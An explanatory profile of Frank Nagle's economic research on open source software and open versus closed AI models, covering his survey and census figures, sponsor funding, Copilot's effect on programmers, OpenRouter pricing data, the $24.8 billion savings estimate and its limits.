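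The foundation had already published a survey on the same question that February. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), in *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*, reports its main result, based on 567 responses, that contributing brings $2.50 in benefits for every dollar spent. His account doesn't name Nagle as an author. The survey found returns per dollar of $3.60 for code, $3.20 for community work, $2.40 for financial support and $4.80 for contributions to foundations. If these were shares of one budget, the overall return could be $2.50 only if nearly all the spending were financial, but the 2024 funding report found that 86% of it was labour. The figures probably come from different groups of respondents, so a company shouldn't add them up. Any calculator that uses answers like these will also depend on the respondents' opinions of their own decisions.

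### Who pays for the research

Nagle's CV lists four Linux Foundation grants, all shared with Lakhani, totaling about $1.66 million: $500,000 in 2018, $509,000 in 2020, $500,000 in 2022 and $150,000 in 2024. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, gave two more grants of $150,000 each. Both sponsors benefit when companies think more highly of open source.

Nagle's main idea predates the grants. In 2014, four years before the first foundation grant on the list, he and Greenstein argued that official statistics miss much of the value of free software. He disclosed the foundation's support in both his 2020 article and his 2022 brief, and the record contains no sign that a sponsor changed a result.

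A sponsor can still influence which questions a researcher asks and which numbers reach the public. When the foundation announced his appointment, it said that contributors see productivity gains "twice as large" as other companies do, but his study found gains of up to twice as large. Employees of the foundation and GitHub also co-authored the funding report, so the sponsors helped do the research as well as pay for it.

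How much this matters depends on whether outsiders can check the work. Whitacre could challenge the $8.8 trillion estimate because Nagle and his co-authors had printed the much smaller alternative in their appendix. The census is harder to check because its rankings come from the scanning firms' private records, so another researcher would need the same firms' cooperation to repeat it.

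## How did he turn to AI, and what does he argue about open models?

Nagle wrote about AI as a security problem before he studied it as part of open source. In April 2020, he and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who worked on machine learning security at Microsoft, published *The Case for AI Insurance* in Harvard Business Review. They warned companies that ordinary cyber insurance might not pay when an AI system failed or an attacker fooled it, particularly if the failure injured someone or damaged property.

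In 2023 he co-wrote a Harvard teaching case (an account of a business decision for students to discuss) about GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot's model was trained on public code, much of it open source. By July 2025, when he had just moved to MIT, Nagle was shifting much of his work to "the intersection of open source and AI", he told Krass (2025) in *Q&A*. He said the MIT group's partnerships with companies had attracted him because companies have the data.

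### What programmers did with Copilot

In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), Nagle and four co-authors studied how having an AI assistant changes what programmers do. Hoffmann and Boysel had worked with him before. The other two, Sida Peng and Kevin Xu, worked for Microsoft and GitHub, which sell Copilot.

GitHub had given Copilot free to maintainers of its most popular open source projects, using a ranking with a cut-off. The researchers compared programmers just above and just below the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should be nearly alike, so if their work differs afterwards, access to Copilot is the likely reason.

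Over two years, the share of work that programmers with access spent on coding rose by about 12%, and the share they spent on project management, which includes sorting bug reports and reviewing other people's changes, fell by about 25%. They also worked alone more and explored more new things. The less able programmers changed their habits most.

The researchers counted actions recorded on GitHub, not hours, so "time" only loosely describes what they measured. It's unclear whether the fall in project management is good. Copilot may have answered questions that people used to ask the maintainers, but maintainers may also have paid less attention to other people's code. The second possibility matters because Nagle's census had shown that some essential packages have few maintainers. The percentages are for an early version of Copilot, which mostly completed lines of code, and may not apply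 to newer tools that write whole programs.

Nagle's other study of AI tools is about who controls them. *Igniting Innovation* (2025), which he wrote with Daniel Yue of the Georgia Institute of Technology, examines PyTorch, free software for building and training AI models that Meta created and later handed to the Linux Foundation. In TFiR's *Frank Nagle on the Economics of Open Source AI*, he said that chipmakers had hesitated to contribute while Meta controlled it and contributed much more after the transfer. That is plausible, since a chipmaker wants PyTorch to run well on its chips but has less reason to improve a program that another company can redirect. But this is one case, and the result favours the Linux Foundation, which employs him.

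### Cheap open models that few people used

Nagle had spent more than ten years valuing programs that had no price. With AI models, he could compare open and closed products sold side by side. He uses "open model" broadly, to mean one whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access, either directly or through licensed partners. Running a trained model, called inference, costs money for both types because it needs powerful computers. Sellers usually charge per million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. A token is roughly a word or part of one.

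In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) collected each model's daily use and prices from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from apps to more than 60 sellers of inference. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue. In one September week, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek, the leading maker of open models by revenue, brought in $76,000.

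The difference in quality was much smaller. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, the open models people used scored on average 89.6% as high as the closed ones. In the first half of 2025, an open model took 13 weeks on average to match the best closed model's score, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. In TFiR's *Why Open Models Hold Trillions in Future Value*, Nagle gives the delay as "three or four weeks", but his own data support three or four months.

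Nagle and Yue report the price gap as both 84% and 87%. For the first figure, they compared average prices week by week and found that open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones, which makes them 84% cheaper. For the second, they averaged prices over the summer and got $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. They don't explain the difference, but it probably comes from the averaging, because the average of many weekly ratios can differ from the ratio of two summer averages. Nagle usually says closed models cost six times as much, which fits the 84% figure, but at the summer prices they cost eight times as much.

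They attribute the gap mainly to competition. Sixteen companies sold access to the open model DeepSeek-V3, each setting its own price. Five providers sold access to Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, all at Anthropic's price. But among open models, the correlation between the number of sellers and the logged price was only -0.23, so the number of sellers accounts for about 5% of the variation. Open models may also be cheaper to run. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap is profit because they can't see what closed models cost their makers.

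To check whether price and quality could account for the low use of open models, Nagle and Yue fitted this equation to the July 2025 data:

ln(tokens) = β₁ ln(price) + β₂ (benchmark scores) + β₃ (open) + error

If users cared only about price and scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, β₃ would be near zero. It was between -1.0 and -2.1, meaning an open model got 63% to 88% less use than a closed model with the same price and scores. In versions of the analysis where the effects of price and scores could differ between open and closed models, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Nagle and Yue present the result as a description of the market, not as proof that openness puts users off.

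### How they reached $24.8 billion

They give the example of Qwen 235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It outscored OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 on GPQA (0.75 to 0.67) and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (0.52 to 0.46). It cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, yet users sent GPT-4.1 far more work.

Nagle and Yue looked for such pairs across OpenRouter in the summer of 2025. Each week, they checked whether each closed model had an open rival that was both cheaper and better on a given benchmark. If so, they moved all of the closed model's use to the rival and calculated the saving. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three ways of choosing among rivals. On average, about 79% of closed-model tokens went to a model with such a rival, and the middle estimate of the saving was 70.6% of everything users spent. They then applied that percentage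 to the whole market for inference in 2025:

70.6% × $35.1 billion = $24.8 billion

The size of the market is itself an estimate. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, put spending at $3.5 billion in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. To estimate the rest of the year, Nagle and Yue assumed exponential growth, with the rate of spending rising about tenfold a year, which gave a 2025 total of $35.1 billion. Their appendix also includes totals of $21.2 billion from a straight line and $24.9 billion from a power curve. With those totals, the saving would be $15.0 billion or $17.6 billion. They considered $35.1 billion conservative because two other methods, based on Google's token counts and OpenAI's revenue, gave $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion.

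For all of these figures, Nagle and Yue assume that OpenRouter, which has about 1% of the market or less, resembles the rest. They call this "a very strong assumption", but they expect it to make their estimate too low, because people who choose a service for switching between models should be unusually willing to try open ones. They left out chatbot subscriptions, customised models and models that companies run on their own machines. They also did not try to value what other developers learn from open models or build on them, which could be worth more than the savings.

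### What the estimate leaves out

A user who pays ten times more for a lower-scoring model may know of strengths that the score doesn't show. Nagle and Yue say benchmarks can miss qualities such as safety, style and a tendency to make things up. Others have since put this more strongly. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls public benchmarks "a very poor measure of model capability", and Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says they leave many of the best closed models' improvements "totally unmeasured". If that was already true in 2025, users got better work for some of the $24.8 billion they spent.

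The estimate also leaves out the cost of switching. In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle acknowledged that companies build whole systems around a closed model and that leaving it "will be costly" in the short run. A company might have to rewrite its instructions to the model and test everything again, then do the same when a better model appears a few months later.

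Some of the saving has nothing to do with openness. Nagle and Yue note that many users were paying for old or expensive closed models when the same companies sold newer ones that were cheaper and better. Their second calculation shows how much this matters. If open models had not existed and their users had moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, spending across the market would have been only 1.0% to 3.5% higher, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year.

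This is the better measure of what open models were worth to their users in 2025 because, unlike the $8.8 trillion estimate for open source software, it compares them with products that someone sold. It could still be too low, because closed models might cost more if they had no open competitors. But the small figure implies that closed alternatives were often nearly as cheap, so users could have made a good part of the $24.8 billion saving without using an open model.

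Most of the $25 billion would move from AI companies to their customers, although Eastwood's article describes it as a saving for "the global AI economy". The economy as a whole would gain if cheaper inference let people do useful things they couldn't afford before, or if open models took less computing power to run. Nagle and Yue did not estimate either effect. Closed-model companies also use their revenue to develop the models that open ones later catch up with, so a sudden switch to open models could slow progress in both.

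### Open models took the lead in 2026

Closed models no longer have the 80% share. The investor Tunguz reported on his blog in June 2026 that open models had 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classified as open or closed. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reported a similar change at Vercel, another company that routes requests to models, where the open share reached 56% in August.

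OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December 2026 show how far the change has gone. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, about eight times as many as Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's most-used model. Anthropic and OpenAI each had one model in the top ten, and those two models together processed about 12% of the top ten's tokens.

This looks like the shift that Nagle and Yue expected, but open models grew mainly by taking on new work rather than by drawing users away from closed models. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), weekly traffic on the platform grew from 7.18 trillion tokens in late November 2025 to 210 trillion a year later. Closed models grew too, though much more slowly than open ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna alone now process more than twice as many tokens as the entire platform did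 in late November 2025. The $24.8 billion saving depends on people moving existing work to open models, and we can't tell from the token counts how much of that happened.

They don't show who earns the money either. Yicai Global reported that Chinese models lead in traffic but that foreign rivals remain strong in the tasks customers pay most for. OpenRouter's users have changed too. Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026) announced in *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, began sending its language-model requests through OpenRouter in November 2026. That adds open-model traffic even if no OpenRouter customer changes models. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

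Closed models are still ahead in capability. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* reported that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on an index of benchmarks, and that open models lagged by about four months on average. That lag is not obviously shorter than the 13 weeks Nagle and Yue measured earlier, although the methods differ. The best open model also cost 60% as much as the closed leader, so a company that needs the strongest open model would save far less than the 84% average from 2025.

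### What he wants from openness

Nagle takes what he calls a "big tent" view, that it is better for a company to open any part of its AI than to keep everything closed. He told Krass that AI has "a spectrum of openness" because a company can release several things, including the code, the weights and the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, sets a stricter standard. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data this standard requires.

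The broad definition suits a study of prices, because anyone who has the weights can compete to run the model. It fits less well with Nagle's argument about safety. He told Krass that unless an AI is fully open, people will struggle to understand how it makes decisions, with consequences for fairness, bias and safety. Most of the models he counts as open don't meet that standard. Outsiders can download the weights and run their own tests without the maker's permission, but a researcher who suspects that a bias came from the training data can't check the data.

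Nagle says many companies wrongly fear that an open model will expose their data, when they can run one on their own servers and send nothing out. He is right, but the low prices in his study came from outside companies that host open models, and their customers do send data out. A business that runs its own model has to pay for computers and staff, and may not save as much. It also gives up what Nagle, in his interview with TFiR, called a "throat to choke", a supplier to hold responsible when something breaks. He expects companies to use both open and closed models, much as Linux runs most servers while closed systems remain common on personal computers.

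Because open models are cheap, Nagle told Eastwood, countries without much money will choose them, and if only China supplies good ones, American influence will shrink. He suggested that the United States might gain by investing in frontier models (the most capable ones) as well as data centres. Chinese companies made most of the open models that outperformed closed ones in his 2025 data, and they now lead OpenRouter's rankings. According to TFiR, African governments are already adapting open models to local languages that most commercial models don't support.

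It is harder to say whether public money is necessary. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to a model's owner. Companies that release open models must therefore expect later gains, and could stop if those gains don't arrive. This gives governments a reason to worry about relying on them, but many companies release open models without a subsidy.

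The main safety objection to funding powerful open models is that nobody can recall them. If people misuse a closed model, its maker can block their accounts or change the model for everyone. Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, they can keep that version and train away its safeguards. Experience with open source software is only partly reassuring. When programmers fix a flaw like the one in log4j, users have a strong reason to install the fix because the flaw endangers them, but someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to switch to a safer one.

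Nagle does not discuss deliberate misuse of AI or catastrophic harm from it in his paper with Yue or in his interviews with Krass, Eastwood and TFiR. His 2020 article on insurance covered companies' losses from attacks on the AI systems they use, not the harm that strangers could do with a downloaded model.
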